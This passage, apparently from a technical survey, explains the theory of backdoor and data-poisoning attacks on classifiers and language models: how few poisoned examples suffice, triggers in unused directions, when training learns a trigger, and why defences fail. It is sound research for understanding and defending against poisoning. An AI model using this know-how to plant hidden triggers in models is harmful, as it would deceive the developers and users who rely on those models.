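The effect is stronger in experiments than the theorems can explain. Sanyal and colleagues built a small data set from 4,000 noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, and flipped some of the labels. In one setting, over a range of flip rates, the trained network's test error stayed very close to zero while its adversarial error jumped. In the network's internal representations, most of the successful adversarial inputs lay close to mislabelled training points of the opposite class. Early in training, when the network had fitted only the correct labels, far fewer adversarial inputs succeeded.

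Paleka and Sanyal dropped the assumption about single-class balls and proved a version for any data in a bounded region. But the number of examples their result requires grows with the number of small balls needed to cover that region. For 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, they estimate it would need 10^784 examples, although the effect already appears with 50,000.

No better theorem can hold for every interpolating classifier. Paleka and Sanyal show that, for points spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, some classifier can fit 1.01^d noisy examples and remain robust to moderate changes in its inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and in that many dimensions 1.01^d is about 19 trillion. The points are so far apart that small changes rarely move an ordinary input into a spike, the small region where the classifier fits a noisy label.

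Paleka and Sanyal suggest that networks do worse because of the shape of their spikes. In their illustration, all real data lies on a line in a plane. A network can make a very narrow correction along the line, where nearby examples constrain it. No examples constrain it off the line, so the correction can spread out there like the bar of a T. Ordinary inputs stay on the line and get correct answers, but many of them lie directly beneath the bar, so a small push upwards changes the answer. Paleka and Sanyal don't present this as an established account of real networks. If it is roughly right, a correction looks like a spike only from within the clean data.

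Sanyal and colleagues found that removing wrong labels does not by itself make a network robust. Fragility can have other causes, so a developer can't conclude from it that someone has poisoned the network.

### Five wrong labels in a linear model

In a linear model, it is possible to calculate the cost directly. A change of length α to the input changes the prediction by at most α‖θ̂‖, where ‖θ̂‖ is the length of the weight vector. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, show that in the benign regime the minimum-norm interpolator has a squared length of at least a constant times

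nσ² / (total variance of the weak features).

Absorbing the noise in the weak features takes large weights.

In the example from the previous section, the five wrong labels raise ‖θ̂‖ from about 1 to 4.45. An input change of length 0.89/4.45 = 0.20 is therefore enough to flip the sign of a typical prediction of 0.89, while the inputs have a length of about 1.4. The table extends the example to 10,000 training points and increases the number of weak features from 10,000 to a million, keeping the total variance the same.

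| Training points | Wrong labels | Change that flips a typical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 0.22 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 0.02 |

With no wrong labels, the change has to wipe out the strong feature, which is the real evidence for the class. With five wrong labels, it runs mostly along the private directions of the mislabelled points and leaves the strong feature almost intact. Using a hundred times as much clean data barely helps, so in this model the vulnerability depends on the number of poisoned points and hardly at all on their share of the data.

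Hao and Zhang keep the noise level fixed or let it fall slowly, so the number of wrong labels grows with the data, as in the last row. The ordinary error then goes to zero, but the adversarial risk, measured as the squared error after the worst permitted change, goes to infinity. They attribute this to the noise, because an interpolator of noiseless data never has longer weights than the true rule. They also prove the result for very wide two-layer networks in the neural tangent kernel regime.

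A ridge penalty shortens the weights, but under some further conditions, any penalty that keeps the adversarial risk bounded makes the ordinary error far larger than it would be without one. By contrast, Chen, Cao and Gu (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarially Robust Linear Classification*, found that linear classifiers trained on deliberately perturbed inputs can fit noisy labels and still come close to the lowest possible adversarial risk, if the perturbations are moderate. Hao and Zhang consider the two results compatible, because Chen and colleagues' result applies when there is little noise.

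### The curse of sample size

Those results concern particular methods. *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression* (Peng and Yang, 2026) shows that, for regression with random noise and a smooth true function, even the best possible interpolator is less robust than the best possible method of any kind. Its error under attack is larger by an amount equal to the largest squared noise among the training points within the attacker's reach, averaged over inputs.

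If the attacker can move an input by r in d dimensions, about nr^d training points are within reach. While this number is well below 1, the extra error is proportional to it. Once the number reaches about 1, the adversarial error stops shrinking, and for larger values the error grows like log(nr^d). At that stage, always predicting zero would be more robust than any interpolator.

Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". For a fixed r, more data put more noisy points within reach, so the largest error among them goes up. In one of their simulations, an interpolating method's adversarial error rose from 1.23 to 2.25 as the training set grew from 80 to 300 points. The adversarial error of a similar method that didn't interpolate fell from 0.19 to 0.12. They also trained a neural network to predict cars' fuel consumption from weight and horsepower. Between the 30th and 1,000th pass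 through the data, the ordinary test error rose by 14%, while the adversarial error more than doubled.

The curse is weaker in higher dimensions because the points are further apart. A looser fit also weakens it, and the extra error disappears if the model may miss each label by a margin on the order of √(log n), which is about the size of the largest random errors.

The curse depends on wrong labels continuing to arrive with new data. An attacker who inserts a fixed number of examples doesn't benefit from it, because the number of spikes doesn't increase as the clean data grow.

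### One chosen input, or any input with a trigger

Spikes are well suited to targeted poisoning. If the attacker's target input is itself in the training set with a wrong label, an interpolating model gives the wrong answer on it by definition. One poisoned example is enough to do this, and the clean error need not change noticeably. If the target only resembles the poisoned example, success depends on the width of the spike. Trained networks seem to have fairly wide spikes, so a close resemblance may be enough. The attacker also knows where the spike is, whereas someone exploiting accidental label noise would have to search for one.

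The theorems on adversarial risk show that for most inputs some small change causes a mistake, but the change can differ from input to input. A backdoor trigger, however, has to work on all of them, including inputs far from every poisoned example. The theorems don't guarantee that one pattern can do this, and in the regime that Frei and colleagues analyse, mislabelling a whole class of inputs doesn't even affect new members of that class. Backdoored networks behave differently. In the digit experiment, the trigger also worked on digits that the attacker had never poisoned.

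The linear model comes closer to having a backdoor. Adding 47% of one mislabelled point's private pattern to a typical input of the same true class is enough to flip the prediction, even if the two inputs otherwise have little in common. The linear correction has this effect because it continues indefinitely in its direction, whereas a narrow bump around the training point would not reach that far. This pattern belongs to a single example, but an attacker who plants a trigger puts the same pattern into many different examples. The corrections then add up along the shared direction, and the model learns a general rule about the trigger, as the unused-directions account describes.

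## A backdoor as a second rule in directions that clean data leave unused

In the unused-directions account, a backdoor is a second rule for features that never vary in clean data. Manoj and Blum's theory specifies when such a rule is possible and how many poisoned examples are enough for a model to learn it.

### What counts as a trigger and as a successful attack

The theory uses two labels, +1 and −1, and assumes that some true classifier h\* labels all clean data correctly. The developer chooses a model from a class H that contains h\*, such as all linear classifiers. Because h\* makes no mistakes, the developer expects a training error of zero and accepts any model in H that reaches it.

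A patch function describes what a trigger does to an input. It must preserve the true label, so that h\*(patch(x)) = h\*(x) for practically all clean inputs. The patch can make a visible change, such as adding an odd character to a spam message, but it can't replace the message's text with a genuine invoice, because the result would no longer be spam. For a linear classifier, any shift parallel to the class boundary qualifies, as does any shift too short to carry a clean input across it.

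The attacker picks a trigger and a target label t, takes m random inputs from the other class, adds the trigger to them and labels them t. For the attack to succeed, some model in H must fit all the clean and poisoned examples. The trained model must also, with probability at least 1 − δ, label at least a fraction 1 − ε of new triggered inputs from the other class as t. This must hold for every size of the clean training set.

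This framework makes the strong assumption that the attacker knows the clean distribution and h\*, but the attacker adds the trigger to randomly drawn inputs instead of designing each poisoned example.

### Why more clean data do not dilute the poison

Suppose a model computes a weighted sum of features and outputs its sign. Clean data use only some of the features, and the others are always zero. The trigger leaves the used features as they are and moves at least one unused feature away from zero, always in the same direction. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack then succeeds with a poison count of the order of

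(1/ε) · (VC(H) + log(1/δ)).

VC(H), the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, is the largest number of points that the models in H can label in every possible way. The size of the clean set does not appear.

An unused feature can be a blank pixel or the difference between two pixels. If two pixels have the same brightness in every clean image, their difference is always zero in those images, and a trigger could make it nonzero by brightening one pixel and darkening the other.

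The proof first constructs a model that fits all the training data, both clean and poisoned. The model keeps the weights of h\* and adds a weight on the unused feature that is large enough to outweigh any clean score. The unused feature is zero on clean inputs, so the added weight doesn't change the model's output on them.

The rest follows from ordinary learning theory, applied separately to the clean and poisoned examples. A model with no training errors gives the label t to every poisoned example, and these examples are a random sample of triggered inputs. If that sample is large enough, the model will also give the label t to nearly all new triggered inputs. The clean examples provide the same kind of guarantee for clean inputs. Neither guarantee depends on the size of the other sample. Collecting a hundred times as much clean data cuts the poison rate to about a hundredth but leaves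 the guarantee for triggered inputs unchanged.

The count is constant, but it can be large. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so linear classifiers for these images have a VC dimension of about 3,072. For an attack success rate of 95%, the expression above comes to roughly 60,000 before including the unspecified constant, which exceeds CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. The bound is this high because it covers every model that fits the data, including the one least useful to the attacker. It is even less informative about neural networks, since, as Manoj and Blum acknowledge, arguments from VC dimension cannot explain why networks do well on new data.

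### The linear case

Let the clean data lie in an s-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space, with s smaller than d. Let w\* be the weights of the true classifier, chosen to lie in the same subspace, and let the trigger u be a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. Now change the weights from w\* to w\* + 2u. The score of a clean input x is

(w\* + 2u) · x = w\* · x,

because u · x is zero. The score of the same input with the trigger is

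(w\* + 2u) · (x + u) = w\* · x + 2.

In a spam filter that scores legitimate messages +1 and spam −1, the change has the following effect.

| Message | Score with w\* | Score with w\* + 2u |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimate, no trigger | +1 | +1 |
| Spam, no trigger | −1 | −1 |
| Spam with trigger | −1 | +1 |
| Legitimate with trigger | +1 | +3 |

If some spam scored −5, the added weight would have to be more than 5.

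The weight on u adds 2 to the score of any input that carries the trigger, however little the input resembles the poisoned examples. Unlike a spike, this weight is not tied to any one training point. Its effect is broader than the theorem guarantees, which covers only new triggered inputs drawn in the same way as the poisoned ones.

In the digit experiment, the backdoor worked on many but not all images from the unpoisoned digit classes, so the network's response must have depended partly on the rest of the image.

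In a deep network, the relevant direction may lie in the internal features rather than the input. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) estimates such a direction by subtracting the average features of clean inputs from those of triggered inputs. The method relies on the trigger shifting many inputs in roughly the same way.

### How training divides the work between a rule and spikes

Existence proofs do not show which solution training will find, but we can work it out for the minimum-norm interpolator in the earlier example with 100 training points. Each input again has one strong feature, equal to the true label, and 10,000 weak ones. We add a trigger feature that is 0 in clean data and 1 in five poisoned examples, which belong to class −1 but are labeled +1.

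The interpolator puts a weight of 0.97 on the strong feature and 1.64 on the trigger. A poisoned example would score −0.97 from its strong feature alone. The trigger lifts this to 0.67, and the example's private weak features supply the remaining 0.33. A new triggered input from class −1 lacks those private features but still scores about 0.67, so the model puts it in the wrong class.

With m poisoned examples, the shared trigger provides m/(m + 1) of the correction and the spikes provide the rest. With one poisoned example, each provides half, and a new triggered input scores 0.01, almost exactly on the boundary. With two, the score is 0.34. The spike account and the unused-directions account therefore both apply in this model, with the rule contributing more and the spikes less as more poisoned examples share a trigger.

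The shared trigger also reduces the damage to clean inputs. With the trigger, the weight on the strong feature falls only to 0.97, compared with 0.89 without it, because the trigger accounts for most of the conflict between the poisoned labels and the true rule. In this model, a backdoor is therefore harder to notice in a test score than the same number of accidental errors.

Raising the number of training points to 10,000 and the number of weak features to a million changes the score of a triggered input only from 0.671 to 0.667. The attack depends on the number of poisoned examples, as in the theorem, but five are enough here.

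This depends on the direction being completely unused. Suppose clean inputs vary along the trigger direction with a standard deviation of one tenth of the trigger's size. Each clean example then pulls the trigger's weight a little towards zero. To flip a typical triggered input, the attacker needs about 1 + 0.01n poisoned examples among n training points. That is two when n is 100 and about 100 when n is 10,000. For large training sets, the attacker therefore has to poison about 1% of the data rather than a fixed number of examples.

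Other theoretical work also links a backdoor's success to how little clean data vary in the trigger's direction. According to *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (2023), even an arbitrarily small trigger can succeed in a direction in which clean data do not vary. If no such direction exists, the attacker's best choice is the direction in which clean data vary least. *When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) finds that, for a given trigger strength, models are most sensitive along the directions in which the data vary least.

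### Memorization capacity

For models that are not linear, Manoj and Blum measure the room for a second rule by a quantity they call memorization capacity. Take a true classifier h\*, a model class H and a clean distribution D. The class can memorise k irrelevant sets on top of h\* if there are k non-empty sets of inputs X₁, …, Xₖ, with no overlap, that meet the following condition. For every choice of labels b₁, …, bₖ, each +1 or −1, some model ĥ in H satisfies

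ĥ(x) = bᵢ for all x in Xᵢ, and P(ĥ(x) = h\*(x)) = 1 for x drawn from D.

The memorization capacity is the largest number k of disjoint sets to which models in H can assign every combination of labels, one label per set, while still agreeing with h\* on clean data. The sets are called irrelevant because clean data fall into them with probability zero. Otherwise, a model could not give a set either label and still agree with h\* on clean data. The capacity is never larger than the VC dimension of H, because taking one point from each set gives k points that H can label in every way.

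In a backdoor attack, each possible trigger defines a set made up of all the inputs from the non-target class with that trigger added. An attack can meet the definition of success if and only if H can memorise at least one of these sets. The number of poisoned examples needed is of the same order as before, whatever the size of the clean set. If the capacity is k, an attacker can plant k triggers at once, each with its own target label. For linear classifiers, the capacity is at least d − s, so when the data fill 100 of 784 dimensions, an attacker can plant at least 684 triggers.

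A capacity of zero rules out an attack. If an attack could succeed with arbitrarily low clean error, the set of triggered inputs would have probability zero under the clean distribution, because otherwise the model's wrong answers there would keep its clean error above a fixed level. The true classifier gives the set one label and the backdoored model gives it the other, while both are right on clean data, so H can memorise the set and its capacity is greater than zero.

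This standard is so strict that even a trigger found in only one in a billion ordinary inputs fails to meet it. A capacity of zero therefore rules out backdoors that cause no performance loss, but a backdoor may still exist whose performance loss is too small to measure.

Capacity is zero, for example, when the clean data fill a disc and the class boundary is a straight line through the centre. If H contains only such lines, the only way to change the model is to turn the line. Turning it by one degree changes the answers in two thin wedges that make up 1/180 of the disc, so the clean error rises by about 0.56 percentage points. The clean data leave no region free for a second rule. Capacity is also zero for linear classifiers with a boundary through the origin whenever the clean data fill a solid convex region.

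A more flexible class of models can have capacity even if clean data fill the entire input space. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the true label changes once in that range, but the developer's models can change their output up to 11 times. Matching the true label takes one change, which leaves ten. Mislabeling an isolated point takes two, one to switch the output at that point and one to switch it back immediately afterwards, so the capacity is at least 5.

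Such a correction is a spike, so memorization capacity includes spikes as well as unused directions, though spikes are less useful to an attacker. A few isolated points can carry a backdoor only if the trigger turns every input into one of those points, which erases nearly everything else in the input. A trigger that leaves a message readable or an image recognisable produces a different input for each message or image, so the model needs a memorised set that extends across the data to cover them all.

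### Random triggers and limits on the weights

Manoj and Blum show that the linear attack also works with a randomly chosen direction if the input space has enough dimensions, so the attacker doesn't need to know which directions clean data use. A random vector of length 1 is spread evenly over all d dimensions, so the part inside the s-dimensional data subspace has a length of about √(s/d). With s = 100 and d = 10,000, the part inside has a length of about 0.1 and the part outside has a length of about 0.995.

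The part inside must be shorter than the margin γ, the distance from the class boundary to the nearest clean input, or the trigger might change the true class. The original theorem requires d to be at least on the order of s log(s/δ)/γ². *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (Manoj, 2025) lowers this to (s + log(1/δ))/γ². For s = 100 and a 1% chance of failure, the new requirement is about nine times smaller, ignoring constants. Extra input dimensions therefore help the attacker even when they carry no information about the classes.

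Adding the second rule makes the weight vector longer, and a developer can limit that length. In the linear example, if w\* has length 1, then w\* + 2u has length √5, or about 2.24. More generally, suppose that some weight vector of length 1/γ gives every clean input a score of at least 1 on the correct side, and that the trigger has length at most γ. The developer allows only weight vectors of length at most 1/γ, and counts any training example with a score below 1 on its labelled side as an error.

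To work, the backdoor has to raise some input's score from −1 or lower to +1 or higher, a change of at least 2. With the permitted weights, a trigger of length γ can change a score by at most γ × 1/γ = 1. Therefore, no permitted model can fit all the training data if it contains enough clean and poisoned examples. There must be enough poisoned examples that any model fitting them would also respond to the trigger on new inputs.

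That error can reveal the poison, but it is limited as a practical defence. The developer has to know the margin of the clean data, which is hard to measure on a training set that may be contaminated. The leftover error also doesn't identify the poisoned examples, and ordinary label noise, which the theory excludes, would produce such error too. Manoj and Blum also analyse filtering and adversarial training as defences.

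### One poisoned example

*Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks* did not settle when an attack can succeed with a vanishing share of poisoned data. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single poisoned example can be enough, even if the attacker has seen none of the training data. The attacker must still know the size of the training set, the learning algorithm and its settings, a limit on the length of the inputs, and the range of the model's outputs. For linear regression, the attacker must also be able to query the finished model.

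The proof for linear classifiers uses a random direction, which in high dimensions is likely to be nearly perpendicular to every training input. If the trained model did not fit a large enough poisoned example, that example's pull on the weights would outweigh the combined pull of the clean data and the penalty on large weights. Training would not have reached its optimum, so the finished model must fit the poison. With high probability, adding a strong enough trigger to any clean input then makes the model give it the attacker's label.

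The attacker makes up for having few poisoned examples by using a larger trigger. The trigger length needed for the guarantee grows with the training set when the trigger lies in a direction that clean data use, because its small overlaps with all the clean examples can add up. An unused direction has no such overlaps, so the required length does not depend on the number of clean examples.

Peinemann and colleagues also prove that when the backdoor uses a direction that clean data leave unused, the poisoned linear model makes exactly the same predictions on clean data as a model trained without the poison. The weights split into a part along the unused direction and a part at right angles to it. Clean inputs involve only the part at right angles, and the poisoned example involves only the part along the unused direction. By Pythagoras' theorem, the penalty on squared length is the sum of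 the penalties on the two parts, so training optimises each part separately.

In the 100-point example, by contrast, the poison slightly lowered the weight on the strong feature because the poisoned examples also contained ordinary content with the wrong label. The poisoned example here lies entirely in the unused direction.

For other directions, the guarantee about clean data is looser. It bounds the model's error on clean data by its error on the mixture of clean and poisoned data, divided by 1 − 1/n. For n = 1,000, dividing raises the bound by only 0.1%. However, under the bound's assumptions, each random draw produces the poisoned example with probability 1/n. A training set of n draws would then include it only about 63% of the time, whereas in the attack it is always present.

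The result for neural networks covers ReLU networks with any number of layers but requires stronger assumptions. The networks have no bias terms (constants added inside each unit), very wide layers, and weights that stay close to their random starting values. The proof replaces gradient descent with an idealised, continuous version. The attacker also needs a limit on how quickly the network's output changes near the poisoned example.

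In a network without bias terms, doubling an input doubles the output, so rescaling an input never changes its class. If an attacker adds a large enough multiple of the poisoned pattern to an input, the result, once rescaled, is the poisoned example plus a small remnant of the original input. This is close enough to the poisoned example that the network gives it the attacker's label. The same argument would work for a spike with some width, so it shows that one example can create a backdoor in such a network, but not that the network has learned a second rule that works alongside the ordinary content of an input.

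The experiments used seven standard data sets, with training sets of 1,000 to 50,000 examples. The tasks included detecting spam, telling vehicles from animals in CIFAR-10 and predicting the age of shellfish. The experiments tested linear models and ReLU networks with three or five hidden layers. In the classification tasks, the poisoned models gave the attacker's label to every triggered test input. Performance on clean data mostly stayed the same, with a modest drop in some cases.

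To test the claim of identical predictions, Peinemann and colleagues added an extra feature to the data and set it to zero in every clean example. The clean and poisoned linear models gave the same predictions, to two decimal places, on all 100 test inputs. This result confirms the theorem, but in a direction the researchers had created themselves. They suggest that real data may contain similar directions, such as pixels that are never used or attributes that never change.

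The poisoned examples were often much smaller than the proofs require. For spam detection and CIFAR-10, they were no longer than the longest clean input. The spam trigger was also within that length, but the CIFAR-10 trigger was about four times as long as the longest clean image, so a simple limit on input length would have blocked it. Peinemann and colleagues did not study whether their attack could evade detection.

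## A backdoor as an easy feature that is learned early

Unused directions explain how a model can learn a second rule without changing its answers on clean data, but not when in training it learns that rule. If a trigger is an easy feature, the model should learn it early.

### Hats, antlers and triggers

Many defences treat poisoned examples as outliers and look for them with robust statistics, a set of methods for partly corrupted data. These methods need a description of the clean data, for example that its values roughly follow a bell curve, and nobody has such a description for photographs. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) argues that without one, nothing distinguishes a trigger from a naturally occurring pattern in the data.

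To illustrate this, they pasted computer-generated hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Each altered picture was still a fairly plausible picture of a cat, with the correct label, but adding a hat to a picture of something else pushed the trained classifier towards "cat". Adding a tennis ball to a picture likewise pushes a classifier trained on the unaltered ImageNet towards "tennis ball", and deer antlers have a similar effect in CIFAR-10. A filter strict enough to remove the hats would probably also remove rare natural features, and models need many of those to do well on new data.

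These examples do not prove impossibility, and they are most convincing where the labels are correct. Many attackers also change the labels, and the label "dog" on a picture of a horse conflicts with everything in the picture except the trigger. One defence that Khaddaj and colleagues discuss uses this conflict by assuming that poisoned examples never improve accuracy on clean ones. Attacks with correct labels can get around this defence.

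*A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Li and Liu, 2024) also objects to equating triggers with spurious features, which are patterns that happen to go with a label. Spurious features occur in correctly labelled examples, possibly throughout the data. In the attacks the paper studies, the trigger occurs only in a small number of examples from the other class, and the attacker has changed their labels. This difference could help someone looking for the poison, but it matters less for what the model learns, because training uses only the inputs and labels, not who supplied them.

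### What each extra poisoned example adds

Khaddaj and colleagues turn the idea into something measurable. Let g(k) be the model's average output, in favour of the given label, on examples that contain a certain pattern but were not in its training set, when exactly k training examples contain the pattern. The strength of the pattern at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k).

To estimate it, they put a small red square into 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and gave those images one fixed label. They then trained 100,000 models, each on a random half of the data, so the number of poisoned images varied from model to model. When a poisoned image was left out of a model's training set, the model's output for the attacker's label on that image rose steadily with the number of poisoned images in the set. The output on clean images did not depend on that number.

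Narrow spikes can't produce the first result. The second result is that poisoning caused no measured increase in clean error across a very large number of models.

The researchers then assumed that a backdoor is stronger than any other pattern that occurs in the same number of examples. They reasoned that a successful attack changes the model from not responding to the trigger to responding to it, so at some point adding one more poisoned example must make a large difference. They tested the assumption in eight settings by measuring how well estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. The result was 97% or higher in seven of the settings.

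The eighth, with 5% of the images poisoned, scored 61%. Half of the training set still contained so many poisoned images that adding one more made no difference, so the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero. With smaller subsets, the score rose to 99%. The assumption had failed because the models had learned the backdoor too thoroughly, so the failure hardly counts against the feature account.

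Deleting the most suspicious tenth of the images worked well. In one setting, accuracy on triggered images rose from 19.9% to 85.1%, while clean accuracy fell by 1.6 percentage points. But each setting required training 100,000 models, which would be infeasible for a large language model.

### Random mislabels come late

The spike and feature accounts conflict most directly over the order of learning. With random label noise, a network usually learns the true classes before it fits the wrong labels. Feng and Tu (2021), in *Phases of learning dynamics in artificial neural networks*, trained a small network on 4,000 handwritten digits, some with random labels. During the first 10 epochs (passes through the training data), the test error fell quickly, while the error on the mislabelled digits rose slightly because the network increasingly predicted their true class. Little changed until about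 epoch 70. Between epochs 70 and 200, the network fitted the wrong labels, and its test error rose. With a larger share of wrong labels, the network took longer to fit all the training data, but its test error reached its minimum at nearly the same time.

Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024), in *Why Is SAM Robust to Label Noise?*, explain why a model fits correctly labelled examples before mislabelled ones. An example's gradient is the model's confidence in an answer other than the label, multiplied by the sensitivity of the output to the parameters. At the start of training, that confidence is about the same for every example. The correctly labelled examples are in the majority and their gradients point in similar directions, so the model fits them first. Their gradients then shrink, and those of the mislabelled examples dominate. This order did not hold in Liu and Lu's experiments, in which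 each training step used the whole data set.

The same mechanism suggests that models learn backdoors early. Poisoned examples with the same trigger and label have gradients that point in a similar direction from the first training step, whereas the gradients from random mislabels largely cancel because the errors share no pattern.

### Poisoned images usually come early

In the best-known test of this, *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) poisoned 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images with each of nine attacks and trained a convolutional network on each poisoned set. They tracked the average training loss separately for poisoned and clean images. This loss measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels.

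For all nine attacks, the loss on poisoned images fell much faster in the first few epochs than the loss on clean images. For six of them, it was almost zero after two epochs. The three slower attacks used either a faint wave pattern across the whole image or changes aimed at the network's internal features, and still succeeded at least 88% of the time. The loss generally fell faster for more successful attacks.

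This is strong evidence against late-forming spikes, but only for heavy poisoning. Ten percent of the training set is 5,000 images, and Li and colleagues found that learning slowed as the poison rate fell. The curves are averages, and some poisoned images kept a high loss. Two of the attacks worked with only 50 or 100 poisoned images, too few for their loss to stand out reliably. After about 20 epochs, many clean images also had a low loss, which limits filters that rely on learning speed.

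Wu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BackdoorBench*, repeated the comparison for three attacks with varying poison rates and trigger strengths. They also found that networks learned poisoned images faster than clean ones in most cases, but not with BadNets, an early attack that uses a small patch as its trigger. With BadNets, the loss fell more slowly on poisoned images than on clean ones, even though the trigger worked on most new images after training.

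They attribute this to augmentation, which randomly crops or otherwise alters images during training and may destroy a small patch. That would fit the earlier result. Li and colleagues left augmentation out of their attacks, reasoning that it weakens backdoors, and their network learned the BadNets patch within two epochs. But the two studies also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't settle the cause.

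Another exception involves an attack that leaves all labels correct. Wu and colleagues examined the 500 images that stood out for their low loss early in training. At a poison rate of 10%, all 500 were poisoned, but at 5%, none were. The makeup of the target class may explain the difference. Such an attack alters only images of that class, and 10% of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images, which is the entire class. At 5%, half of the class is clean, so the network has to learn the class's natural features anyway, which makes the trigger less useful.

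Gradient measurements support this mechanism. For one attack, gradients from poisoned images agreed with one another more than those from clean images at every poison rate, especially early in training. At a rate of 0.1%, or 50 images, there were too few poisoned images for their gradients to dominate. Wu and colleagues also counted how often the network predicted an image's training label after one epoch but not after the next. It forgot poisoned images in this way less often than clean ones only if the poison rate and the trigger strength were high enough, so rare or faint poison looks a lot like noise at first.

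### When the trigger comes first

Li and Liu derived a condition for the order in a two-layer convolutional network. Each image in their model consists of patches. One patch contains one of K equally common features that reveal the class, and the trigger replaces a background patch. Write r for the poison rate, ‖u‖ for the size of a natural feature, ‖v‖ for the size of the trigger and σ₀ for the scale of the random starting weights. Ignoring constants, the training times needed to learn the trigger and the natural features are

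T(trigger) = 1 / (r σ₀‖v‖³) and T(features) = K / ((1 − r) σ₀‖u‖³).

The cubes come from the network's activation function, which responds weakly to small inputs, so the network starts learning larger patterns sooner. For K = 10, the table lists the time taken to learn the trigger divided by the time taken to learn the natural features.

| Poison rate | Trigger as large as a feature | Trigger three times as large |
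|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 0.03 |
| 1% | 9.9 | 0.37 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 3.7 |

Values below 1 mean that the network learns the trigger first. If the trigger appears in one example in a thousand, the network learns it after the natural features, even if it is three times as large as one of them. With more variety in the clean data (a higher K), the network learns the trigger earlier relative to the natural features, because each natural feature appears in fewer examples.

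In the first formula, the time to learn the trigger is inversely proportional to the poison rate, so the network needs a fixed total amount of exposure to the trigger. If this also holds for training in small random batches, the model needs a certain number of encounters with poisoned examples, however much clean data surrounds them. The poison rate would then determine whether the model learns the trigger before the clean task, and the number of poisoned examples would determine whether it learns the trigger at all in a given number of epochs.

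The derivation assumes that images have no noise and that the trigger overlaps very little with the natural features. Real images meet neither condition exactly, so the numbers in the table are only a rough guide.

### Models that learn the task and miss the backdoor

If a backdoor is an easy feature, it may seem odd that a model could learn the real task without it. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Learning Curves*, found settings where this happens. They trained models to minimise

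loss on clean data + β × loss on poisoned data + λ × penalty on complexity,

and raised β from 0 to 1. A backdoor learning curve plots the loss on triggered test inputs against β. If the curve drops steeply near zero, even lightly weighted poison is enough to plant the backdoor. The horizontal axis is the weight of the poison and not training time, so a steep curve doesn't by itself show early learning.

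The curves dropped faster with a higher poison rate, a larger or more visible trigger, and a weaker penalty. In flexible models, the loss on clean test data hardly changed as the curves dropped. But support vector machines, a type of kernel classifier, with a strong penalty and a broad similarity function were often unaffected by the trigger and still classified clean images well. Fewer settings achieved this when the trigger was larger.

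Cinà and colleagues conclude that a simple model has to become more complex to learn a backdoor. The same happened in linear models, which cannot form a bump around a single image, so this result is not evidence for spikes, even though spikes also require flexibility. When they trained a linear classifier to tell 7s from 1s, the poison increased its weights in the corner of the image where the trigger was. The model had learned a rule about those pixels, which required larger weights, and a strong penalty on weight size prevents this.

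They also fine-tuned two pretrained image networks, ResNet18 and the larger ResNet50, on photographs of ten kinds of objects.

| Network | Poison rate | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 5% | 10 | 95.9% | 41.6% |
| ResNet18 | 5% | 50 | 97.4% | 52.6% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 10 | 97.8% | 72.0% |
| ResNet50 | 5% | 50 | 98.8% | 80.7% |
| ResNet18 | 15% | 10 | 95.7% | 88.0% |
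| ResNet50 | 15% | 50 | 98.9% | 95.1% |

In the first row, the network had nearly learned the task, but the backdoor failed more often than it worked. This is probably partly because the networks were pretrained, so they had little left to learn about ordinary photographs, and partly because the attack was unusually demanding. The network had to label a triggered image of class 1 as class 2, one of class 2 as class 3, and so on. The trigger alone does not predict the label in such an attack, so the network has to recognise the object first and can hardly learn the backdoor before the task.

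The initial slope of the curve was less informative for these networks because it was within half a percent of its maximum in every case, while the attack success rate ranged from 42% to 95%.

### Language models

All of those experiments used image classifiers and many passes over small data sets. There is less direct evidence on whether language models also learn the backdoor first, and it mostly concerns small models. *Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* (2024) found that BERT, an early language model, learned the link between trigger and label much faster than the link between text and sentiment when fine-tuned on poisoned film-review sentences.

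*Acquiring Clean Language Models from Backdoor Poisoned Datasets by Downscaling Frequency Space* also separates what the model learned into low frequencies, which change slowly from one input to the next, and high frequencies, which change abruptly. A spike consists largely of high frequencies. The backdoor's high-frequency share was typically about a hundredth of the clean task's, so by this measure what BERT learned for the backdoor was smoother than what it learned for the clean task.

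But pretrained language models can also learn the task first. Moderate-fitting, a defence by Zhu and colleagues, restricts fine-tuning so that the model fits its data less closely. *Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) reports that it kept accuracy on ordinary text at about 92% while holding attack success to 11% for one attack and 42% for another. If models always learned the backdoor first, limiting the fit should have reduced accuracy on the task before it weakened the backdoor.

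Larger models often train on a text only once, so they have little opportunity to form a spike through repeated correction. *Gaperon* (2025) trained a family of English and French language models with harmless triggers that make them switch language. The pretraining data had 25,600 poisoned samples per trigger spread through it, each occurring once. The finished models responded to the triggers at a high rate in 1,000 documents that were not in the training data, so they must have learned something that the poisoned samples had in common.

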